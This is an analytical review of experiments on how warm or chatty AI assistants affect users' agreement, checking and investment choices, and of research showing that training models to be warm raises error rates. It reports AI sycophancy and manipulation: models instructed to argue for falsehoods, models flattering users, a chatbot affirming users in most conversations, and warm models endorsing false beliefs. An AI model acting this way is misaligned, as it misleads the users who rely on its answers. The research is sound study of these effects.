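The researchers recruited 231 people online and kept 199 after removing those who had paid too little attention. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four options and an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, which hunted in Nepal and northern India. When the chatbot got this question wrong, it named the *Anopheles* mosquito, which kills by spreading disease rather than by eating people.

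A button below the chatbot opened Google results for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the address of each page they visited. After each question, participants had to say which option the chatbot had chosen, so its answer was hard to ignore.

The researchers first generated two neutral answers to each question, one right and one wrong, and then had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", continued with emotional words and emojis, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The two groups therefore read the same claims in different tones, whereas in the experiment with the robot Pepper, the cold version gave bad advice. Rewriting finished answers also avoids the loss of accuracy that can come from training a model to be warm. However, the instructions for the warm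 chatbot also asked for "human-like language", so the experiment didn't vary warmth alone.

Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The neutral chatbot also scored above the midpoint of 4, so the experiment compared a very warm chatbot with a mildly warm one. A curt chatbot might have produced a bigger contrast.

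### Agreement rose, but checking did not clearly change

The table gives the estimated effect of the warm tone on each behavior. A positive number means that people with the warm chatbot did it more.

| Behaviour | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the chatbot a message | −0.72 | .388 |
| Opened another AI source | 0.24 | .751 |
| Opened an ordinary website | −0.59 | .502 |
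| Chose the right answer | 0.18 | .225 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | .030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | .057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | 0.47 | .077 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 0.72 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by *e*^0.72, or about 2. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant with the neutral chatbot had about a 35% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer, or odds of about 0.55. Roughly doubling those odds gives about 1.13, or a 53% chance.

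Doubling the odds of agreeing less than doubles the chance. For example, a 90% chance would rise to only about 95%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.1 to 3.9, so the true effect could be barely noticeable or much larger than the estimate.

People with the warm chatbot agreed with more wrong answers without becoming less accurate. One reason is that each question had three wrong options, so a person could reject the chatbot's mistake and still choose another wrong answer. Another is that they also seemed to agree more when the chatbot was right. On the questions where the chatbot was wrong, the estimated effect on accuracy was negative, but small and far from significant (−0.29, p = .347).

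The finding of "no effect" on checking is much less precise than it sounds. People opened an ordinary website for about 55% of questions. By a rough conversion of the interval, the warm tone could have changed that figure to anywhere from about 40% to a little over 60%. A 15-percentage-point fall would matter a good deal in practice, and this experiment could easily have missed it.

Still, acceptance can change while verification doesn't, because people have to interpret the evidence they find. The evidence in this experiment was often confusing, because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who checked the mosquito answer could easily find pages that seemed to confirm it. The number of ordinary pages people opened was almost unrelated to their accuracy (−0.03, p = .663).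 Yazan and colleagues also cite five earlier experiments in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

A check was unlikely to catch the error, which made it less worth doing. A friendly tone could sway a person left with two plausible answers. It is less likely to sway someone checking an invoice, since the account number either matches or it doesn't. Warmth might therefore matter less to a user who opens the invoice than to one who looked up the mosquito, but it would be a mistake to judge a payment assistant's safety only by how often its users open invoices.

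People who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing so as a way to check a chatbot's answers. But the advantage came entirely from differences between people, since the same person did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. People who consult a second chatbot may already be better at this sort of question.

### Does warmth act only on errors?

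Yazan and colleagues think that warmth influences people subconsciously when they are uncertain. On their account, a wrong answer conflicts with what people find elsewhere, and the friendly tone makes them more likely to agree with the chatbot. They stress that warmth had a significant effect on agreement only when the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The estimates for wrong and right answers are 0.72 and 0.66, though, which are practically the same. One falls just below the conventional threshold of .05 and the other just above it. That doesn't show that the effects differ. For a typical participant and question, the models imply roughly these rates of agreement:

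| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is right | 75% | 85% |
| Chatbot is wrong | 35% | 53% |

In the periscope experiment, *d*′, a measure of how well students told good advice from bad, would be 1.06 with the neutral chatbot and 0.98 with the warm one. So the warm tone seems to have made students more willing to agree with the chatbot whether its advice was good or bad, but hardly any worse at telling the difference.

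Even the general effect is uncertain. Yazan and colleagues hypothesized that warmth increases agreement with the chatbot's answers. The most direct test of this, which uses all the questions, was not statistically significant (p = .077). The researchers also estimated the effect of warmth in eight main models. If warmth had no effect and the eight tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below .05 about a third of the time.

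Another problem is that the models adjust for how much participants trust chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, but participants reported both after seeing the chatbot's answers. If a warm tone makes a chatbot seem more trustworthy or capable, these adjustments remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Comparing the raw rates of agreement in the two randomly assigned groups would avoid this.

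If warmth increased agreement only with errors, users would lose nothing if the chatbot dropped it. If warmth increases agreement generally, it involves the same trade-off as the more persuasive voices. In a trivia quiz with a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, the warm tone would then make people more accurate overall.

Payments could be different, and nobody has tested whether the rates in the table apply to them. If they applied to the electrician's invoice, with the same error rate, loss and late fee as in the example about voices, the warm tone would add £1.80 per proposal in wrong payments and save about 50p in late fees.

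The evidence that warmth works subconsciously is weak. When the researchers asked people how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its tone. Four of them counted the tone against the chatbot, including one who called it "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". But many participants never saw the warm version, and nobody saw both, so few had much reason to comment on the tone.

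The idea about conflicting sources would be easier to test. If it is right, warmth should have had little effect on people who opened no other page, because they saw nothing that contradicted the chatbot. If warmth affected them as much as it affected everyone else, something else would have to explain the effect, such as politeness or a belief that the chatbot was more capable.

A related experiment changed people's beliefs about chatbots but not the wording of the chatbot's answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. In the second of the paper's two studies, 604 people then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. The companion video made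 people credit language models with more thoughts and intentions, but it barely changed how often they agreed with Theta, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in all four groups.

This fits Nass and Moon's view that social responses to machines don't depend on believing the machine has a mind. It could also mean that a video seen beforehand has less influence than the tone of the answer.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a video's effect differed between sound and unsound answers, a comparison that is necessary for testing the claim about warmth and errors. People who had watched the machine video agreed with self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups, and the difference in how they treated consistent and self-contradictory answers was significant (p = .012). But half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so people couldn't tell which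 option to choose from the contradiction alone.

### People who always check and people who never do

Most people either checked every question or checked none, a much clearer pattern in the browser logs than any related to warmth. Of the 199 people, 82 opened an ordinary website for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for some. If each person had independently had a 55% chance of checking each question, about six people would have checked every question and two would have checked none.

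The questions varied in difficulty but made almost no difference to who checked. Trust in chatbots made a large difference, with an increase of one standard deviation lowering the log-odds of opening a website by 2.72. The estimate for the warm tone was −0.59 and not significant. Because people rated their trust at the end, some may have based the rating on what they had just done. The split also explains why the estimate for warmth is so imprecise. Most people did the same thing all six times, so 1,194 answers provide little more information about checking than 199 would.

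Yazan and colleagues conclude that verifying depends mainly on the user's own tendencies. That seems right for this task, but the task gave people little reason to vary how much they checked. Every question carried the same 10 pence reward and the survey took about 20 minutes, so a participant could sensibly decide at the first question how often to verify and stick to that. Someone who never looks up a fact about dolphins might still read every invoice. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), from the same team, tested warm advice on a flood budget, where more is at stake.

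Only 33 people said they always check, while 115 said they check under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounds wrong. So at least 49 people opened a website for every question without saying they always check. They may have found all six answers doubtful, or checked more than usual because they knew the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey left after reading about the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

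Surveys give a similarly mixed picture. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), users described checking as routine more than a reaction to suspicion, and only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said that a high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check.

Observed behaviour can look much less careful. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate of any system tested. However, clicks on references are a poor measure of checking. In Yazan and colleagues' logs, people who wanted to check went elsewhere, and only 1% of the ordinary pages people opened were links the chatbot had supplied.

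The split gives designers reason not to expect much from changing tone alone. A plainer chatbot might lead some users to accept fewer wrong answers, but there is no sign here that it would get many of the 63 to check.

### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 123, 128, 420 and 386 people. Each person answered 30 two-option questions, such as which way a helium balloon moves when a car accelerates (forwards). They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so they had only their own knowledge and the adviser's arguments to rely on.

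The adviser was usually GPT-4.5, but it was GPT-5 in the last experiment. The researchers told it to argue for a particular answer, true or not. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some people and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person.

In the first experiment, people learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose assistant had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. In the second experiment, nobody learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89% respectively. These final questions were the ones people felt least sure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the assistant less persuasive.

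People were more cautious in judging the assistant than in acting on its advice. In the first experiment, those who had seen it make four mistakes rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still took its advice. In the second, people correctly sensed that the bad assistant was wrong more often than the good one, but followed it just as much. Users of a payment assistant may get as little feedback as the participants did.

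The third experiment made persuasion harder. The last question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half the conditions replaced the conversation with a one-line hint that stated the wrong answer without reasons. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

| Assistant's record | Conversation | Hint |
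|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Overall, conversation persuaded 42% and hints 17%. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong did slightly better than the one that had always been right, but with about 50 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .351).

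The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants following the same instructions. People ended up with GPT-5's answer in 83% of their conversations with it, and with the human adviser's answer in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported what the person already thought. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%.

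### Conversation, arguments or charm?

Having a conversation with people instead of giving them a hint roughly quadrupled the odds of persuading them, while the warm tone in Yazan and colleagues' experiment roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that a chatbot's tone may matter less than whether people can talk with it.

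The human advisers also held conversations, with about as many messages, but persuaded fewer people, so conversation can't be the whole explanation. The model's messages were roughly four times as long, and it used calculations or mathematical reasoning in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The hints contained no reasoning. Much of the apparent effect of conversation may therefore come from the model's ability to produce a plausible argument for almost anything.

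Jones and colleagues didn't hold tone constant either. They told the model to be casual and to "build rapport", and it flattered people in about a third of its conversations. The odds that it would succeed were about 2.5 times higher when its first message included flattery, even after the researchers adjusted for how the person had opened the conversation. But they didn't assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree.

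The results from the two models also suggest that flattery isn't essential to persuasion. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, but was still highly persuasive. An experiment could separate the effects of conversation and warmth by giving everyone the same argument, either as a single paragraph or in a conversation, and in either a warm or a neutral tone.

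Conversation led people to accept more false claims than hints did, but it increased their acceptance of true claims far more. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, among people who received no feedback and disagreed with the assistant, conversation persuaded 81% when the assistant was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints persuaded 25% and 32%, respectively.

One reason may be that people could ask questions, and some false positions were hard to defend. Across the experiments, the model gave up in 8% of the conversations where it had to argue for something false, and in one of the 1,467 where it argued for the truth.

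This advantage for the truth depended on how sure people were. Jones and colleagues estimate it at about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident in their first answer, and about 1 point for those 50% confident. On these figures, a user who remembers the electrician's account number might well catch a mistake by questioning the assistant, but a user who has no idea what the number should be would be about as easy to persuade of a wrong number as of the right one.

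## Warm advice when more is at stake: public budgets, money and risk

Each question in the quiz with the warm chatbot was worth only 10 pence, so participants had little reason to resist a friendly tone. People with more to lose might consider the consequences and focus more on the advice itself, unless their response to the tone is automatic.

However, researchers can raise the stakes either by describing a disaster or by giving participants something of their own to lose. A flood in an invented city doesn't increase a participant's own loss, so under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, someone paid a fixed fee still does best by finishing quickly. Imagined stakes might make people more careful anyway, but they didn't stop people from deferring to random advice in the simulated drone strikes.

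### A flood barrier for an imaginary city

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide on public spending in a fictional city that planned to build an automatic flood barrier. Experts had assessed the barrier's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

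The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone and never told people how to decide. It showed warmth to about half of the participants by praising their questions and adding emojis. It also tailored its explanations to about half of each group, warm and non-warm, using analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejection |
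|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The neutral assistant without tailoring reduced confidence in the experts the most. Without tailoring, warmth made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, a standardised effect of −0.15 (p = .031), which corresponds to a small *d* of about 0.3. With tailoring, the warm assistant was slightly more persuasive than the neutral one, though not significantly. Averaged over both, warmth lowered persuasion by 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = .431). So the finding that warmth lowers persuasion applies only to the untailored assistants.

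Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and emojis made the assistant seem less competent or more intent on persuading. This would fit the prediction that a chirpy banking assistant seems less able than a terse one, but the experiment can't confirm it. Its "competent trust" scale measures the assistant's perceived honesty, impartiality and integrity, not its perceived knowledge of floods. The warm answers were also easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for readability, the effect of warmth alone shrank to −0.10 and was no longer significant. As the researchers note, this doesn't settle whether warmth had an effect, because the warm wording itself changed how readable the answers were.

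Warmth made no visible difference to decisions. Across all groups, 86 of 151 approvers switched after talking to a warm assistant and 80 of 140 after a neutral one, or 57% in both cases. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 11 percentage points either way. In the quiz, a warm tone roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. A similar effect here would have raised the switching rate from 57% to about 73%, which the experiment would probably have detected.

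The 57% is harder to interpret. Only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected the budget moved the other way, so people weren't just changing their answers at random. But the experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered without an assistant or read the same arguments on a page, and many people who have heard only one side will change their minds when they hear the other. The researchers had also invented both sets of opinions, and neither was correct, so switching wasn't a mistake and the experiment measures influence, not overreliance.

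Average confidence in the experts fell only from 67 to 60, yet more than half of the approvers withdrew their approval. This may be partly because they were asked whether to approve the budget "as is", and someone could still think well of the experts but want to spend a little less. In the pooled robot studies, by contrast, human likeness changed reported trust more than it changed behaviour.

People who said they knew more about AI were also more likely to reject the budget after talking to the assistant, even though they rated its honesty and integrity lower. In the Leiden quiz, however, people who said they knew about AI changed their answers less often. Self-reported knowledge therefore seems a poor predictor of who will resist an assistant's advice.

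Participants didn't live in Harborview or pay its taxes, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that tone may have mattered little because a wrong decision had no personal consequences. This reverses the usual expectation that tone matters most when little is at stake. Someone who doesn't care about the answer may not feel uncertain enough to be swayed by a friendly tone.

### An investment adviser that chats

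A conversational manner had much larger effects in four experiments with private investors. Hildebrand and Bergner (2020), in *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, studied robo advisers, which are programs that ask clients about their finances and appetite for risk and then recommend a portfolio. Some participants filled in an ordinary online form, while others answered the same questions in a chat window, where the program usually added replies such as "Great, thanks!" and emoticons.

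In one experiment, the adviser recommended the opposite of what each of 154 investors needed. It offered cautious investors a growth portfolio with 85% in stocks and risk-takers a portfolio with 5%. Of those who had used the chat, 73.4% accepted the unsuitable portfolio, compared with 40.0% of those who had used the form. Among cautious investors, the figures were 71.2% and 38.0%. A cautious client who put £10,000 into the wrong portfolio would have £8,500 in stocks, compared with £500 in the safest portfolio. If stocks fell by 30%, the client would lose £2,550 on them instead of £150.

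The gap of 33 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 19 to 48, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from warmth, because the chat was both friendlier than the form and more like a conversation. Hildebrand and Bergner separated the two only in an experiment with 307 people that measured trust and the impression of the firm. Emotional trust averaged 3.27 out of 7 for the form, 3.90 for a chat without friendly replies and 4.37 for a chat with them. Taking turns therefore produced more than half of the increase. One item on the trust scale was about whether the system had shown "a warm and caring attitude", so the friendly chat could have scored higher without being trusted more.

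If acceptance of bad portfolios followed the same pattern, warmth would explain less than half of the 33 points. Nobody tested this, but it would fit the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which conversation persuaded far more people than a one-line hint. Hildebrand and Bergner also gave nobody in this experiment a suitable portfolio, so the results don't show whether chat users were worse at spotting a bad recommendation or more willing to accept any recommendation.

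A warning about the adviser's motives did little to help. In another experiment, 259 investors learned that an ideal portfolio had 30% in actively managed funds. The adviser then recommended a larger share, which would mean higher annual fees. Investors who used the form chose 33% on average, and those who used the chat chose 44%. Some investors also saw a prominent notice that the system might be programmed to act in the company's interest. Chat users who saw the notice still chose 40%. The drop of 4 points was not statistically significant, though a larger experiment might show that such notices have some effect.

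Chat users also spent almost twice as long on the advisory process (288 seconds versus 162). A slower interface evidently doesn't make people more careful if they spend the extra time chatting.

In the remaining experiment, participants could win real money based on their choice. Each of the 309 participants had 100,000 virtual coins and decided how many to let the adviser invest. Chat users invested 62.7% of their coins and form users 55.7%. The researchers picked one participant at random and paid them 1% of their surplus in dollars, so a surplus of 8,000 coins would earn $80. With a 1 in 309 chance of being picked, that prize was worth about 26 cents on average to each participant.

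The rules also make it hard to call the chat users careless. As Hildebrand and Bergner describe the game, players shared in any gains but didn't pay for losses, and coins they held back earned nothing. Investing everything therefore maximised the expected payout, and 19.4% of chat users did so, compared with 7.8% of form users. The experiment shows that a conversational manner can affect a choice with a small real reward, but it didn't test what people do when they could lose their own savings.

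### A cheerful adviser and a cautious one

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) varied the AI adviser's personality but kept the conversational format the same for everyone. The analysis included 31 people recruited through a university, who played investors described in a short text, such as someone who wants steady dividends. Each person discussed four stocks with an extroverted adviser and, in another round, four with a conscientious one. Both advisers ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta.

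After each round, participants ranked the four stocks by how much they wanted to invest in them. The researchers compared this ranking with one based on an expert's judgement of which stocks suited the investor. Their measure was Spearman's rho, which for four items without ties is

rho = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 10.

Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1. Someone who swaps the expert's top two stocks is one place out on each, so the sum is 2 and the score is 0.8.

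The average was 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one, so neither helped people much. But participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 out of 7, against 4.89, p = .005). Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people put more trust in the adviser that gave worse guidance.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. Across all participants, emotional trust averaged 5.15 for the extroverted adviser and 5.04 for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .600). The difference was statistically significant only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71, p = .034). Judging from the published averages, there were only 17 people in that group.

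The paper also reports no significance test for the difference in guidance. If people ranked four stocks at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.58. With about 30 rankings per adviser, the two advisers' average scores would then differ by at least 0.14 about a third of the time.

Even a solid difference in guidance wouldn't show the effect of tone, because the advisers gave different information. The extroverted adviser emphasized a stock's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. The extroverted adviser was also instructed to be low in conscientiousness. People who hear less about the risks may well choose worse stocks, whatever the adviser's tone.

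Participants seemed bad at judging the quality of advice. In a companion experiment with 29 other people, an adviser that knew the investor's preferences led to better rankings than one that didn't (0.31 against 0.11), but participants trusted the two about equally. Users who can't tell good advice from bad have to judge an adviser by something else, and a cheerful manner is easy to notice. Still, these participants were choosing stocks for an imaginary investor, and they might have questioned the advice more if their own savings had been at stake.

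### When the story gets riskier

Varying the risk and the style in the same experiment tests more directly whether stakes matter. Su did this with 227 people in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a University of Washington thesis that reports full results. Participants read about a woman called Anna who asks a chatbot for advice. In one high-risk version, hackers had tried to get into her accounts and her login details had leaked. In the matching low-risk version, she had received a general notice about data breaches. Other participants read about wearing masks while an outbreak was either returning or fading.

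The chatbot's reply was either a precise list of steps or a longer, supportive message that acknowledged Anna's worries and offered further help. Participants then rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how likely they would be to follow its advice if they were Anna.

The supportive style made people feel more cared for, raising emotional trust by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (p = .044). This increase looked slightly larger in the high-risk stories, though the difference was not significant (p = .170), so these results don't suggest that higher stakes weaken the effect of style.

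Risk did change how emotional trust related to following the advice. In the low-risk stories, people's stated likelihood of following the advice was 0.29 points higher for each extra point of emotional trust. In the high-risk stories the figure was −0.06, a significant difference (p = .011). Trust in the chatbot's competence predicted following the advice at both risk levels. Su concludes that people facing a serious risk care more about whether the adviser is capable than whether it is kind.

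This is the best evidence here that warmth matters less when more is at stake, but it concerns the trust people reported, not the tone they were randomly assigned. Su estimates that, by changing emotional trust, the supportive style raised the likelihood of following the advice by only 0.04 points in the low-risk stories and lowered it by 0.04 in the high-risk ones. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero.

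The comparison has other weaknesses. Participants rated the supportive replies only slightly more supportive than the precise ones (5.69 against 5.36, p = .054). Anna was in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk stories and a college student in the low-risk ones, so her age could explain some of the apparent effect of risk. The chatbot's advice was also sensible. Changing a leaked password is a careful act, so following this advice is more like acting on the robot's warning about the oven than approving a wrong payment.

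A bachelor's thesis from Leiden University used weightier dilemmas. Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I’m a Chatbot*, asked 108 people questions such as which of two patients should get a single intensive-care bed. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, heard a chatbot argue for a position usually 15 to 20 points away from theirs, and answered again. The thesis measures how far people moved with a standard formula:

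weight of advice = (first answer − final answer) ÷ (first answer − advice).

Someone who starts at 70, hears the chatbot argue for 50 and ends at 65 has moved a quarter of the way and scores 0.25. The average score was 0.26 with a warm chatbot and 0.19 with a neutral one, but the difference was not significant. Participants also rated the warm chatbot as slightly less warm than the neutral one (4.04 out of 7, against 4.37), so the result is weak evidence about the effect of noticeable warmth. The thesis also does not test whether a friendly tone makes people accept bad advice, because the dilemmas had no right answers.

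Oleksa did find a larger gap among people who were less confident in their first answers. They scored 0.28 with the warm chatbot and 0.11 with the neutral one (p = .031). This is consistent with the idea that friendliness influences people who are unsure, but it was one of about sixteen such comparisons. If warmth had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant more than half the time. People also counted as "less confident" if their average confidence was below 8.25 out of 10, so the group could include people who were fairly sure. In Harborview, where nobody knew about the project beforehand, warmth made no detectable difference to decisions.

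The thesis's pilot test suggests that an adviser's firmness can matter too. The chatbot in the pilot never changed its position, and participants moved away from its advice in about 27% of trials. One of them explained, "If you’re being stubborn, then I’ll be stubborn too". Even a warm assistant might provoke the same reaction if it kept pressing a user to approve a payment.

### Real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) put real money at stake in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, though they didn't vary warmth. More than 400 people decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that if they won, the researchers would carry out their decision. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

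People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (*d* = 0.92). But they gave £25.80 on average after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of the differences was significant. The donations were a weak test of whether trust matters when people have money to lose, because the chatbot and the human advisers suggested similar amounts when they suggested one (£36.70 and £35.90 on average). People who followed either adviser would have given about the same, even if they trusted one more.

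The chatbot also tended to agree with people, affirming what they were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so in conversation it had evidently moved towards what people already wanted. An adviser that endorses someone's plan won't change it, however much they trust the adviser. With a payment assistant, the danger is that a user who already intends to pay a fraudulent invoice gets no warning.

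In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), people divide a hypothetical $1,000 between investments and then get an offer to consult a professional about using the same strategy with their own money. The stakes of this offer are between imagined and real, because accepting it commits people to very little but concerns their own finances.

None of these experiments randomly assigned a warm or neutral tone while also varying how much participants could lose. Researchers could do this by letting people earn £20 and then having a warm or neutral assistant propose payments from it, some of them wrong. The payments would be 50p for some people and £15 for others. If people approved more wrong payments from the warm assistant than from the neutral one at 50p but not at £15, that would support the view that people weigh how much they could lose. A similar gap at both amounts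 would suggest a more automatic response. Current evidence doesn't strongly favour either view. Su's results weakly support the first, and the large effect of a chat window on investors came from decisions in which they risked none of their own money.

Even if warmth has less effect when the stakes are higher, it could do more damage there. Suppose 2% of an assistant's proposals are wrong, and a warm tone raises approval of the wrong ones by 18 percentage points for a £20 takeaway but by only 1 point for a £50,000 house deposit. The average extra loss is 7p per takeaway and £10 per deposit. The 1-point rise would also be very hard to detect. If approval rose from 35% to 36%, researchers would need about 36,000 people with each tone for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

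## When training for warmth makes the model less accurate

In the quiz with the warm chatbot, the friendly and neutral versions made the same mistakes. But developers usually make a product friendly by retraining the model or instructing it to be warm, which changes its answers and may make them less accurate.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five language models to sound warmer and found that the warm versions made more mistakes than the originals. No users took part, so the experiment did not test whether anyone believed the answers.

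### Five models and their warmer versions

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of ChatGPT's replies as if the user's closest friend had written it, while keeping every fact. They then fine-tuned the five models, training them further to imitate the new replies. The models were Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, all 2024 versions.

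Training a model to use friendlier wording could affect its accuracy because people often soften hard truths to keep the peace. Friendly phrases and a reluctance to contradict therefore tend to occur together in the text that models learn from. Ibrahim and colleagues expected that training a model to use more friendly phrases would also make it less likely to contradict users.

The researchers tested both versions of each model on 500 trivia questions, 500 about common misconceptions, 500 about medicine and 125 about conspiracy theories. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, gives the example of whether coughing helps during a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

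Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the average relative increase was 60%. The original models had been wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test.

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, helps explain the difference because it lists results for each model and each kind of message. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to the error rate, averaged over the four tests.

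| Model | Question alone | Sad user | User states a false belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

The preprint covers 18 kinds of message for each model, and the error rate rose by 10 points or more in only about a third of the combinations. Nearly all of those involved Qwen-32B or Mistral-Small. The range of 10 to 30 points therefore describes the worse cases, and 7.4 points is a better guide to an ordinary question. Even a small increase can matter. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models, made about 50% more mistakes, with its error rate rising from 8.2% to 12.2%.

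The two Llama models also became less likely to decline medical questions. Llama-70B's refusals fell from 633 before warmth training to 50 after it, and Llama-8B's fell from 708 to 56. The medical error rates exclude these refusals. But a refusal at least sends the user to look elsewhere, so when a model stops refusing, the user has one less reason to check.

### Sad users and mistaken users

Some of the test messages included a remark such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." When users expressed sadness, the average gap between warm and original models widened from 7.4 points to 11.9. As the table shows, the gap grew much larger for both Llama models and Qwen-32B, but shrank for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

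Raising the stakes barely changed the gap, which was 7.5 points when the user wrote that a career or a signed contract depended on the answer and 7.3 when the user was just curious.

In other messages, the user stated a wrong answer, such as that the capital of France is London. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm these false beliefs, and their error rate was 11 percentage points higher. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much.

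According to the preprint, the warm models were already 7.6 points worse when the user gave no opinion, so only the remaining 3.4 points of that increase come from a greater tendency to agree with the user. A warm payment assistant that confirms a wrong account number may be deferring to its user, or it may just be less accurate in general.

### Is warmth to blame?

Retraining can damage a model whatever the tone of the new replies. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore retrained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A University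 of Oxford press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, concludes that warmth itself causes the extra errors.

The cold models' results don't quite show that warmth, rather than retraining itself, lowers accuracy. Cold training made Llama-70B more accurate than the original model, so a terse style may improve accuracy enough to hide damage from the retraining. A better comparison would be a model retrained on the original replies, with no change of tone.

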